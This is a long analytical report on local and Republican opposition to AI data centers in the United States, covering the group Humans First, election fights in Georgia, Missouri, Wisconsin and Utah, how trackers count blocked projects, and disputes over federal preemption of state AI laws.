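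Distance is also the main remedy for noise. Cooling fans run day and night, and The New American reports that residents near some data centers told NBC News the sound was like a hovering helicopter. The AI Now Institute links such noise to headaches, stress and poor sleep. These accounts are believable, but they do not show how many people live within earshot. In the open, the sound from a small source drops by about six decibels each time the distance from it doubles, so noise that bothers people beside the fence may hardly bother people half a mile away. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, has asked for noise-reduction technology and for setbacks, which keep buildings a minimum distance from neighbors, according to the Washington Examiner's *War on data centers a front in vital fight for AI*. A county could approve a project and require both in its permit.

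### National security

Humans First fears that the AI systems in data centers will help people make weapons or attack infrastructure. This security complaint is harder to connect to a particular building, because the same system would be just as dangerous if the company trained it in the next county, or in another country, where American officials would have less control over it.

National security is also one of the main arguments for data centers. Hoffman (2026), in *Data Centers and the Environment*, a brief for a conservative women's group, counts about 5,000 working data centers in the United States, 45% of the world's total, with another 3,000 planned. She presents the construction as part of a race to stay ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering*, an opinion piece, goes further and argues that the opposition itself helps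 China. The security argument does not address the concerns of residents whose water pressure has dropped. On security alone, though, supporters have the better case on whether to build data centers, and Humans First's fears make more sense as a reason to regulate AI models than to stop construction.

### What the group asks for, and what local protesters want

Humans First asks for less than its complaints might suggest. According to its website, communities are entitled to fight for transparency, a fair deal and the protection of local resources. The group also objects that companies build without residents' "informed consent", which implies that residents should be able to say no. The objection does not specify who would give that consent, and a county board and voters in a referendum could easily disagree.

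The phrase "a fair deal" is just as open to interpretation. Trump thinks communities already get one, and in a July 15 post reproduced by Sundance, he called the taxes and jobs from data centers "LIQUID GOLD". The consumer group Public Citizen disagrees. Its report, covered by Common Dreams, found that 42 states either exempt data centers from some or all sales tax or have no sales tax at all, and that the sites create few permanent, well-paid jobs. Both can be partly right, because a deal may be fair to a county that collects a lot of property tax but bad for a state that gives up sales tax.

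Organizers from the participating groups gave Reuters more specific demands. They also wanted transparency and protection for local resources, but added well-paid union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. Union jobs are an unusual demand for a protest in the spirit of the Tea Party. A town could enforce such promises through a contract that lets it take back tax breaks if the company does not deliver the jobs.

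Other protesters wanted data center construction to stop. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested against a data center planned by the company CoreWeave. Transformer described the shared goal as stopping data center development immediately and reported that Kremer was making that case to members of Congress. That does not match her group's website or her statement to Reuters that she did not support moratoriums like New York's. Hernando County, Florida, had already approved a one-year pause on applications. The members of No Data Centers Hernando County who joined the Humans First protest wanted a permanent ban, according to *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026).

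A national group like Humans First can coordinate 142 protests without getting everyone to agree on a policy, but a county official who saw the signs outside could easily have thought the group wanted a ban.

### A right to refuse and a ban

Humans First opposes a national moratorium but says that every American has a fundamental right to protect their community and state. A county that can refuse every proposed data center may end up with none, the same result as a ban. That would be common if officials followed public opinion. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 14% of respondents said they would support a data center for AI projects in their own community.

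A ban still differs in practice from a right to refuse, because it settles the question in advance. With only a right to refuse, residents must organize again for each application, often against a company with more lawyers than the county. A county that refuses a project must usually give reasons that fit its own code, and the developer can challenge them in court. But the power to refuse also lets the county bargain for quieter fans, a cap on water use or a larger tax payment before it agrees. Companies have no reason to offer such terms to a county that has already banned data centers.

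This matters most in states like Virginia and Pennsylvania, where local governments cannot pass moratoriums but may still be able to limit data centers through ordinary rules. The AI Now Institute recommends ordinances that cap a data center's water use and restrict projects that do not serve the community. A strict enough ordinance could work much like a ban.

But many communities have no right to refuse data centers, either because zoning allows them by right or because, as in West Virginia, the state has overridden local rules. To put its principle into practice, Humans First would need states to change those laws. That would be a large demand, and in West Virginia it would mean asking Republican legislators to reverse a law they passed.

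A local refusal also does less than a wider ban to reduce the total number of data centers, because the company may build in the next county, where residents then face the same dispute. People who care only about their own wells can accept that, but it will disappoint anyone who wants fewer AI systems.

### The wider AI program

Some opponents of data centers want fewer AI systems. Miquel Vila, an analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Fortune that people with no data center nearby had joined the opposition because they saw it as a way to stop AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) likewise describes land-use disputes as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life.

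Humans First links data centers to the wider risks of AI. Its website lists seven: mass surveillance, job loss, danger to children, danger to "our values", economic disruption, national security and "existential risk", which means human extinction or something close to it. The group also writes there that companies are training these systems "in facilities your community didn't agree to host". Kremer has said that the technology "could wipe us off the face of the planet". In a RealClearEnergy article from the week of the protest, quoted by The New Republic, she named hyperscale data centers, "runaway big tech" and "dangerous AI" as the successors to the bailouts of 2009.

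The group made its most detailed proposal about AI itself in a letter to Trump sent on Friday, May 15, which Axios reported the following Monday. Around three dozen of the more than 60 signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Fortune (2026) noted that many religious Christians distrust AI as a kind of false god. Another signer, Jason Van Beek, came from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

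The signers wanted an executive order requiring companies to have their most powerful models tested and get the government's approval before releasing them. They argued that such models could, or soon would, help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They wrote that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft, and that AI deserved "the same seriousness and care".

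Approval is a much bigger demand than testing, because a government that can only test a model has no power to stop its release, even if it finds the model dangerous. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models for security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that administration officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea of approval. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because inspectors broadly agree on what a safe airliner has to do, while no test can yet show that a general-purpose AI model is safe.

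The signers got very little of what they asked for. On May 21, Trump abandoned plans to sign a weaker order based on voluntary controls, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. In June he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to make the review mandatory, California Insider reported. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's handling of new models was unpredictable, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. The senators and the MAGA signers wanted firmer rules for much the same systems.

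Kremer told AFP that a ham sandwich from a New York street corner faces more rules than AI does. She blamed the lack of regulation on AI executives, who she said were paying off lawmakers. To address this problem, the group's organizers presented a pledge in March to refuse "Big AI" money.

The pledge cannot stop much of the industry's political spending, which goes through super PACs and never reaches candidates for them to refuse. Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, had more than $5 million in support from a pro-AI super PAC, according to Weisberger. He could have signed the pledge and still benefited from every advertisement. The pledge also does not protect candidates from attack. Spitfire News reported that a co-founder of Palantir helped pay for advertisements accusing Alex Bores, the congressional candidate in Manhattan, of profiting from Palantir's surveillance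 technology. The pledge is still useful because it can show voters which candidates are willing to turn down direct donations.

Florida's AI Bill of Rights was a more practical project because it would have put a limit on chatbots into law. Supporting it also put Humans First at odds with the White House over preemption, the use of a federal rule to override state laws. When Kremer went to Tallahassee in March to back the bill, Trump was trying to use an executive order to block state regulation of AI, after a similar measure had failed in the Senate. DeSantis had also broken with the White House over AI.

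None of these measures would decide where a company can build. Conversely, a town could win a quieter data center with its own water supply, and the company would remain just as rich and influential. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders accept that the local complaints are legitimate but fear that they draw attention away from the power of AI companies.

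### Moratoriums

Other opponents of data centers wanted to stop construction first and write the rules afterwards. By June, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states, according to Fortune. Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, banned data centers permanently. Humans First's principle of local control should protect such decisions, even though the group calls itself pro-innovation.

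Statewide pauses also bind towns that want a data center. Maine's vetoed bill, for example, would have stopped the project in Jay, while local control would have let the town decide. This is the best argument for Humans First's position, although it assumes that a data center's effects stay inside the town. A river or power grid usually serves many communities, and the others would have no vote on Jay's decision.

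New York's pause worried the industry because other states might copy it. Trump wrote that the governor, Kathy Hochul, had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in the state. This is wrong because her order is temporary and exempts smaller sites. Trump also argued that the jobs and tax revenue would go to states such as Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona. He may be right about some projects, though several of those states also had strong opposition. In August, Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered what amounted to a moratorium. He paused permits for new data centers until regulators could audit their effects on power, water and local communities (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*).

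In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, both on the left, proposed a national moratorium. Ocasio-Cortez said that more than 100 communities in 12 states had already enacted their own and that Congress had a duty to stand with them. Sanders argued that a pause would give the country time to understand the risks. He warned that AI might become smarter than people within a few years and that humans could lose control of it, according to The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum*.

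Kremer has given almost the same warning, but her group rejects his remedy, a national ban on construction. Her position makes sense as conservative politics, because a ban would be a very large use of federal power and her own supporters would associate it with Sanders. It is harder to defend if AI really could kill everyone. A national pause would at least slow the growth in computing power available for training dangerous systems, although companies could keep using their existing data centers or build abroad. A county's refusal may only move the project elsewhere. To address the larger danger, Humans First asked in May for mandatory approval, but Trump's June order left the review voluntary.

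## How Republican-leaning communities turned against data centers

Conservative towns were fighting data centers well before Humans First existed. In Peculiar, Missouri, a small city in a solidly Republican county, residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar. In October 2024 the city removed data centers from its zoning code, ending a $1.5 billion proposal. Earlier that year a newly elected board in King George County, Virginia, voted to renegotiate a $6 billion deal with Amazon, and its chair said the county was "ready to go to war". Residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every town council member who had backed an Amazon data center there.

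Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers all of these fights and tracks local opposition up to March 2025. By then, at least 142 groups in 24 states were organizing against data centers (the July 2026 protests also numbered 142, by coincidence). Humans First formed ten months later and at first campaigned mostly on other issues. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of local groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026.

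Between November 2025 and June 2026 the issue also reached the ballot in Georgia, Missouri, Wisconsin and Utah.

### Georgia's utility regulators

Georgia's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates, has five members elected statewide. All five were Republicans until November 2025, when two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, beat incumbents in races that were not about any single data center project. According to *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win in Virginia, New Jersey* (Goldman, 2025), Hubbard complained that big technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much higher rates. The conservative site Liberty Nation noted that Georgia Democrats had not won a statewide election for a non-federal office in nearly two decades. Republicans kept the other three seats and control of the commission.

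Georgia is the weakest of the four cases for a conservative revolt. Trump carried the state only narrowly in 2024. Both Georgia Democrats won easily, so some Republicans probably crossed over or stayed home, but nobody knows how many did either, or why. Roytburg (2025), in *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds*, wrote that opposition to data centers helped tip the result. Goldman was more careful and pointed out that no exit polls showed whether voters had data centers in mind. Electricity rates had gone up, and someone angry about a bill could vote against the incumbents without any opinion about data centers. Democrats also did well elsewhere that night, winning the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey.

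### Festus and Port Washington

Festus, Missouri, is in Jefferson County, which voted overwhelmingly Republican in 2024. Its city council had approved a $6 billion data center, and in April 2026 voters replaced members who had supported it with candidates who had run against data centers. Krawczyk (2026) reported in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* that every incumbent lost, while Pluribus News and Liberty Nation put the number at four. Both accounts could be right if only four incumbents were up for election.

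That could hardly have happened in such a Republican area without many Republican votes. But the election came after the approval, and replacing a council does not cancel the old one's decisions. A new council that tries to revoke an approval may end up in court.

In the same week, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city north of Milwaukee, voted by about 2 to 1 to require city leaders to get voters' approval before awarding tax breaks to data centers and other large developments. Residents had put the measure on the ballot in response to a $15 billion data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle that Trump backed. The vote came too late to affect the project.

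Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, quotes Christine Le Jeune, an organizer, who called the result a precedent that other communities could look to. The precedent is narrower than the headline suggests, because the measure does not ban data centers, and a company that can do without a tax break does not need voters' approval. But the measure does let voters veto the subsidy, which is what many people resented.

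Port Washington is in Ozaukee County, which has voted Republican for more than 20 years. The city's voters may lean differently from the county's, and the people who turn out in April may not be typical. But a 2-to-1 margin is hard to reach with one party's votes. If the city's voters were 55% Republican and 45% Democratic, the measure would have needed about 40% of the Republicans to win by that margin, even if every Democrat voted for it.

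### Box Elder County and Stratos

Box Elder County, in the northwest corner of Utah, is so Republican that the party's primary usually decides who governs it. In the spring of 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the TV show *Shark Tank*, proposed a data center complex called Stratos in the county's Hansel Valley. Rogelberg put the cost at $100 billion. The plan included power plants with a capacity of up to 9 gigawatts, according to KSL, a Utah news outlet. By the IEA's measure, that could power about nine million households, several times as many as there are in Utah.

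On April 24 the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a Utah state agency that promotes development with some military element, approved its part of the plan. Stuart Adams, the Republican president of the state senate, led its board. On May 4 the county commissioners passed two resolutions that let the project go ahead.

Utah was in a severe drought, and people objected above all to the water and power the project would use and the harm it might do to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. KSL's *Box Elder County poll finds that large majority, 71% of respondents, oppose* reported that 71% of 513 registered voters polled at the end of May opposed the plans, and 69% said they would sign a petition for a public vote. Adams felt the pressure too, and in June he wrote to O'Leary demanding that he shrink the project by 75%, according to KSL's *Utah Senate president calls for drastic reduction*.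 O'Leary agreed to scale it back.

Adams still lost his primary on June 23 to Stephanie Hollist, a lawyer. Two of the three county commissioners, Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham, also lost theirs. Perry blamed his defeat on his vote for Stratos, according to FOX 13's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*. He said he would vote the same way again, but would make the state explain publicly why it was forcing the project on the county.

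This is the best evidence among the four cases that Republicans themselves turned on officials over a data center, because only registered Republicans vote in the party's primary. But the challengers won by modest margins, with nearly 52% of the vote in one race and nearly 54% in the other, according to News From The States. If the May poll was roughly accurate, many people who disliked Stratos either did not vote in the primary or voted for the commissioners anyway.

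KSL's *Democratic firm behind 'Republican' campaign seeks to oust commissioners over data center* (2026) revealed more than two weeks before the vote that outsiders were also involved. A Democratic campaign firm was behind advertising, presented as Republican, that urged rural Republicans to remove the commissioners. The margins were small enough that the advertising could have changed the result. But it could only work on Republicans who already disliked the project, and the poll suggests there were many.

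Adams's defeat is harder to interpret. The speaker of the Utah house blamed the data center, according to a commentator in Deseret News (2026), who could not remember one mistake ending so many careers since a fight over school vouchers. But Adams had also initiated a change in the law that later helped a relative get a plea deal in a criminal case. Two other Republican legislators lost the same night. A political scientist quoted in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) concluded that voters were paying attention to whether lawmakers served them. Axios Salt Lake City (2026) found the statewide results less clear-cut than the story about Adams.

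Stratos continued despite all of this. KSL's *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash* quotes one response: "Elections change personnel, they don't change the work in front of us." Residents had meanwhile tried to force a referendum, but the county refused. They sued, and in August the county and O'Leary asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Winslow (2026), in *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*.

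The case depended on two legal questions. The first was whether the commissioners had passed a law or made an administrative decision, such as granting a permit. Utah voters can overturn only a county's laws. The second was whether state law made the county's consent "irrevocable" once given (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*). The appeal was still pending in mid-September, two weeks before Humans First's bus tour stopped in the county.

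In November the county elected two new commissioners. On December 2, before they took office, the old commission voted unanimously to ban large data centers outside the county's cities and towns. New data centers there must use less than 10 megawatts of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year (about 3.3 million gallons), which rules out practically any data center built for AI. Stratos, which might use 1,000 acre-feet a year, is exempt. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* gives the project's power capacity as 7.5 megawatts, surely a mistake for gigawatts, since 7.5 megawatts would fit under the new limit.

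The commissioners also zoned Box Elder County's previously unzoned land, most of it for agriculture. Perry explained that without zoning, they had had little power to stop Stratos. Rural conservatives have often resisted zoning, but the Republican commission extended it to almost everyone's land after its absence left residents with few defenses against such a large project.

### What residents said, and how conservative it was

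Tax breaks are a frequent complaint. Kerwin Olson, who runs an environmental and consumer group in Indiana, told Roytburg that technology companies were asking local boards for "huge giveaways" "to build a $3 billion box that creates maybe 30 jobs". Data Center Watch found that conservative activists often cite tax abatements, while those on the left talk more about the environment. Opposition to corporate subsidies has a long history on the right, although Republican legislatures wrote many of the tax exemptions these activists want to end. Some of those legislatures have begun to reconsider. In South Carolina, where Republicans control the legislature and the governorship, a Republican-led bill would restrict the incentives.

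Residents talk just as often about their homes and the character of the place. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Rogelberg that Republicans worry about property values and about an area losing its identity. People who moved to the country, or never left it, do not want to live beside an industrial site. Their wish to preserve the place is literally conservative, but it conflicts with conservative support for property rights when a farmer wants to sell to a developer.

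Higher bills are a less partisan grievance. A resident of Wake County, North Carolina, said of the cost of new infrastructure, "It doesn't go to the developer." The developer later withdrew its plans. Indiana lawmakers had promoted a rule to make data centers pay most of the cost of serving them, but Olson said the first filing under it still left other customers paying nearly 40% of that cost. His group calculated that Indiana households paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than the year before, though data centers may not have caused all of the increase.

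Secrecy was another complaint. Olson described nondisclosure agreements and local officials dining with technology consultants, and Vila listed a lack of transparency among Republicans' objections. Distrust of officials who make deals in private was central to the Tea Party, though Democrats dislike such deals too. The Utah commentator in Deseret News raised a fear with deeper roots on the right, that data centers are part of a "big-brother surveillance state".

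Much of this evidence is secondhand. Olson leads an advocacy group and Vila studies the opposition for a living, and neither is a rural Republican describing his own views. Rena Schroeder is a rural Republican who cast her first presidential vote for Ronald Reagan. In March 2026, she suggested at a Republican precinct meeting in Falls County, Texas, that the party call for a ban on data centers. When the meeting would not accept this, she said the only thing she would revise was "my commitment to the Republican Party" and left, according to Liberty Nation's retelling of a Texas Tribune story.

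National arguments did little to persuade people with complaints like these. Olson said people stop thinking about beating China once their bills go up and their children are sleeping in the basement to escape the noise.

### Counting the fights

Reporters most often quote a figure from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Data Center Watch, which calls itself objective and nonpartisan, is a project of 10a Labs rather than an activist group. Gizmodo (2026) describes 10a Labs as an AI research and red-teaming firm, meaning that it tests AI systems by attacking them.

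Data Center Watch publishes its totals for free but charges for the full project list, so most people who repeat its figure of 75 cannot check it. The likely buyers are developers and investors worried about political risk, and a large total helps convince them that the risk is real. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the definitions behind the figure, though it is not evidence of exaggeration.

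Data Center Watch's researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. In its first report, the group defined a project as "blocked" when officials permanently refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and as "delayed" when opposition has disrupted the original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. It found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so more than two-thirds of the $64 billion in the report's title was only delayed.

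Some of those delays were short. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a permit in March 2024, but the city council granted it in August. The project still counted as delayed because it had lost five months. A $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, also counted as delayed, although the county had approved it in a 3-2 vote.

Even the label "blocked" can overstate what opponents achieved. One Arizona project accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and in August announced a similar one in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the first one remained listed as blocked. The residents who fought the first project had some success, but they did not reduce data center development in the country by $14 billion.

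A lawsuit that only delays construction may still end a project by making it too expensive or too uncertain to finish. The largest project on the delayed list was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. In March 2026 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that the rezoning was invalid, and both developers have since given up, according to the University of Florida.

Other trackers count only cancellations and get much lower numbers. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reported that Heatmap Pro, a data service from the energy news site Heatmap, found 25 projects canceled after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. A third firm, Sightline, had only nine canceled projects in its database in February, and Axios'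 *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) noted that most of the affected projects faced delays.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 ($156 billion) |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 ($130 billion) |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 ($68 billion) |
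| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled after local opposition | At least 25 |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Canceled after local opposition | More than 20 |
| Sightline | In its database, February 2026 | Canceled | 9 |

Roughly one in four of the disruptions that Data Center Watch counted in the first quarter of 2026 may have been cancellations. This comparison is rough because Data Center Watch and Heatmap News may not track the same projects. Heatmap News also described its early data as preliminary and probably an undercount. Local opposition is seldom the only cause. Data Center Watch warns that power supply, regulation and the market also affect whether a project goes ahead. A developer that cannot get electricity may blame local opposition instead.

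TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported second-quarter figures in September that were much lower than the first quarter's. Towns were increasingly passing moratoriums before any developer applied, and the count includes only proposed projects, so the figures could have fallen even if people had not lost interest.

Most projects met no organized resistance. Heatmap found that 99 of 770 planned projects, or about one in eight, were contested. Resistance also does not always work. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later.

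### Whether these were right-wing revolts

Data Center Watch's first report also looked at elected officials in districts where companies were considering large projects. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed one, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. This doesn't show that Republicans are more hostile to data centers, because developers mostly choose Republican states, where more of the local officials are Republicans. In Texas, nearly 60% of the data centers planned or under construction are in districts that voted for Trump and sent a Republican to the state house, according to The Texas Tribune's analysis. Comparing the parties would also require knowing how many officials from each stayed silent or were in favor. The figure does show that many Republican officials were willing to oppose projects by early 2025, when opposing data centers was much less popular.

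Many of the campaigns brought together different kinds of people from the start. The groups Data Center Watch counted include local chapters of the environmental organization Sierra Club, as well as homeowners who had never organized anything. In Virginia, environmentalists, conservationists and homeowners' associations formed a coalition in 2023. In Lyon Township, Michigan, residents began a recall of all seven township board members over a proposed data center. A Trump supporter and a Republican who had never accepted Trump worked together there against an ordinance they thought favored the industry. One Michigan resident said he was still conservative but no longer felt Republican.

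"Republican-leaning communities" is therefore a better description than "the right". People in these places were often protecting a particular valley or electricity bill. They accepted help from whoever offered it, and having voted for Trump did not stop them. One Texas Republican who had voted for him told MS NOW that she would give up every other conservative issue and vote for a Democrat if that would stop the data centers near her. It is unclear how many people would actually do that. Data Center Watch has a commercial interest in taking such threats seriously, yet its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found only "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

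## Why some Republican leaders broke with the White House over AI

Residents of Festus and Box Elder County were fighting specific data centers, but most of the best-known Republicans who broke with Trump over AI first disagreed with him about whether states could regulate AI at all. They added data centers to their case as the White House pushed to build them faster.

### What the White House wanted

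Trump issued an executive order and *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. In the plan, science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described a race for "global dominance" in AI that the country had to win, as it had won the space race. They argued that whoever had the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Their slogan for building data centers and the power plants to run them was "Build, Baby, Build!", and they promised that the construction would create high-paying jobs. Electricity was one reason for the hurry, because American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, according to a White House summary of the plan.

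Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and the power lines, turbines and chips they depend on. A project can qualify for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if a cabinet secretary designates it. Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. He also told agencies to find more ways to exempt projects from environmental review. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a review. The order also opened federal land, including parts of military bases, to data centers.

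The order sped up only federal permits and took no zoning power away from counties. But it put federal money and land behind an industry that many rural voters were starting to resent. The AI Now Institute, a critic on the left, says the government has already started bailing out AI companies, the same complaint the Tea Party made about banks in 2009.

Conservative critics blamed Sacks more than any other official. He came to the White House from technology investing and summed up his approach as "We've got to let the private sector cook", a line that the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quoted approvingly. He had allies outside government, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, Perrotta (2026) reports that a White House correspondent for The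 Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI. One, led by Andreessen, wanted to go faster, and the other three were united against it. If that count is right, Sacks's side was outnumbered among the president's supporters but was still setting most of the policy.

### The fight over state AI laws

In the spring of 2025 the House passed Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a budget measure that would also have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. (Reporters usually called this ban a moratorium, but it would not have paused construction.) Sacks and Kratsios supported the ban, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

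Congress had not written general AI rules of its own, so a ban on state AI laws would have left many uses of AI with no specific rules at all. Conservatives did have a respectable case for the ban. The Blaze's *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations* argues that each new state law adds compliance work and makes it harder for new companies to enter the market. Unlike Microsoft, a start-up with ten employees cannot afford lawyers for fifty states.

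Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI regulation included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium*, as well as the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the ban, reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who was leading the push for it. They agreed on a five-year ban that would spare certain state laws. She withdrew from the deal the next day, June 30, warning that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. In an all-night session that ran into July 1, she joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed the amendment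 99 to 1.

That margin makes the Republican revolt look bigger than it was. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) explains that a few Republican dissenters were enough to defeat the ban because Democrats were united and the Republican majority was slim. Once the ban was certain to fail, most other Republicans probably saw no reason to go on record supporting it.

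House leaders looked for a way to revive the ban that November, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill too, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. Trump complained that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something", and on December 11 he acted without Congress by signing an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

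A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used lawsuits and the threat of losing federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal bill that would override conflicting state laws.

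The order barred Sacks and Kratsios from proposing to override state laws on child safety, or on data center infrastructure "other than generally applicable permitting reforms". Raw Story reports that the White House had revised an executive order that year after a backlash from Trump's base, and these exemptions may have been part of the revision. They limit only what the two advisers could ask Congress for, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law. The AI Now Institute reads the phrase about permitting as a sign that the administration wants to override local control of data centers. That reading may be too suspicious, but the phrase is vague enough to allow it.

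Opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws united conservatives with different concerns. Defenders of states' rights object when Washington overrides a state law on any subject. Critics of technology companies may not care which government regulates the industry, but in 2025 the states were the ones doing it. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made both arguments in a November 2025 post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025): "Stripping states of jurisdiction to regulate AI is a subsidy to Big Tech". The alliance might not survive a strict federal law, because some of the critics would welcome one while the defenders of states' rights might still object.

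### Josh Hawley

Hawley, a senator from Missouri, is the clearest example of a critic who wants federal rules. He opposed Cruz's attempts to block state laws, but his own bills would apply in every state. They would make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI, bar them from training models on copyrighted works and limit minors' access to chatbots, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

In February 2026, Senator Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act. It would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the public grid and give existing ones ten years to leave it. Households would get priority on the grid, and operators would have to publish how much power they use, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity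 Costs* (2026). The bill covers data centers of 20 megawatts or more, which includes some ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. In KBIA's *Sen. Josh Hawley wants data centers to build their own power plants* (2026), Hawley said of the companies, "They can absolutely afford to pay for their own electricity, and they should."

Missouri had already tried a milder approach with a state law that required utilities to protect existing customers from the cost of data centers. In November 2025, regulators approved a special rate for data centers, but a consumer group thought it still favored them. Hawley's bill would avoid most arguments about how to divide the cost of a shared grid, but it would also rule out cases where a data center uses spare capacity and lowers everyone else's bills.

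In June 2026, Hawley wrote about the Festus election in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). He described residents asking about their bills and water while the council pointed to the developer's promises, and he wanted "binding legal requirements, not hollow promises". A week later, he told the Teamsters' closed convention in Las Vegas that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

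Hawley may run for president in 2028, and he has urged Republicans to see the political advantage in his position. His party in Congress had not adopted his approach to data centers. E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* counts the GRID Act among the more aggressive bills and describes congressional Republicans as far from agreeing on a strategy.

### Ron DeSantis

DeSantis could do more than Hawley because he governs a state. He announced his AI Bill of Rights on December 4, 2025, a week before Trump signed the preemption order, and warned of "an age of darkness and deceit". Along with rules on chatbots, he proposed letting local governments refuse data centers, keeping them off agricultural land and barring utilities from charging Floridians to subsidize the centers, according to WLRN's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025). He said a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws would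 put "every state in handcuffs".

After Trump signed the order, DeSantis replied that only Congress could preempt the states. He was right, but he made the order sound more harmless than it was. In Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025), he said Trump's exemptions covered much of what Florida was planning, and that Florida would win if the government sued. He also had a good answer to the argument about China, saying that China was not competing to make chatbots that harm children. According to Insurance Journal's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026), he told Floridians in his annual address in January to imagine waiting for power after a hurricane while a data center got it first.

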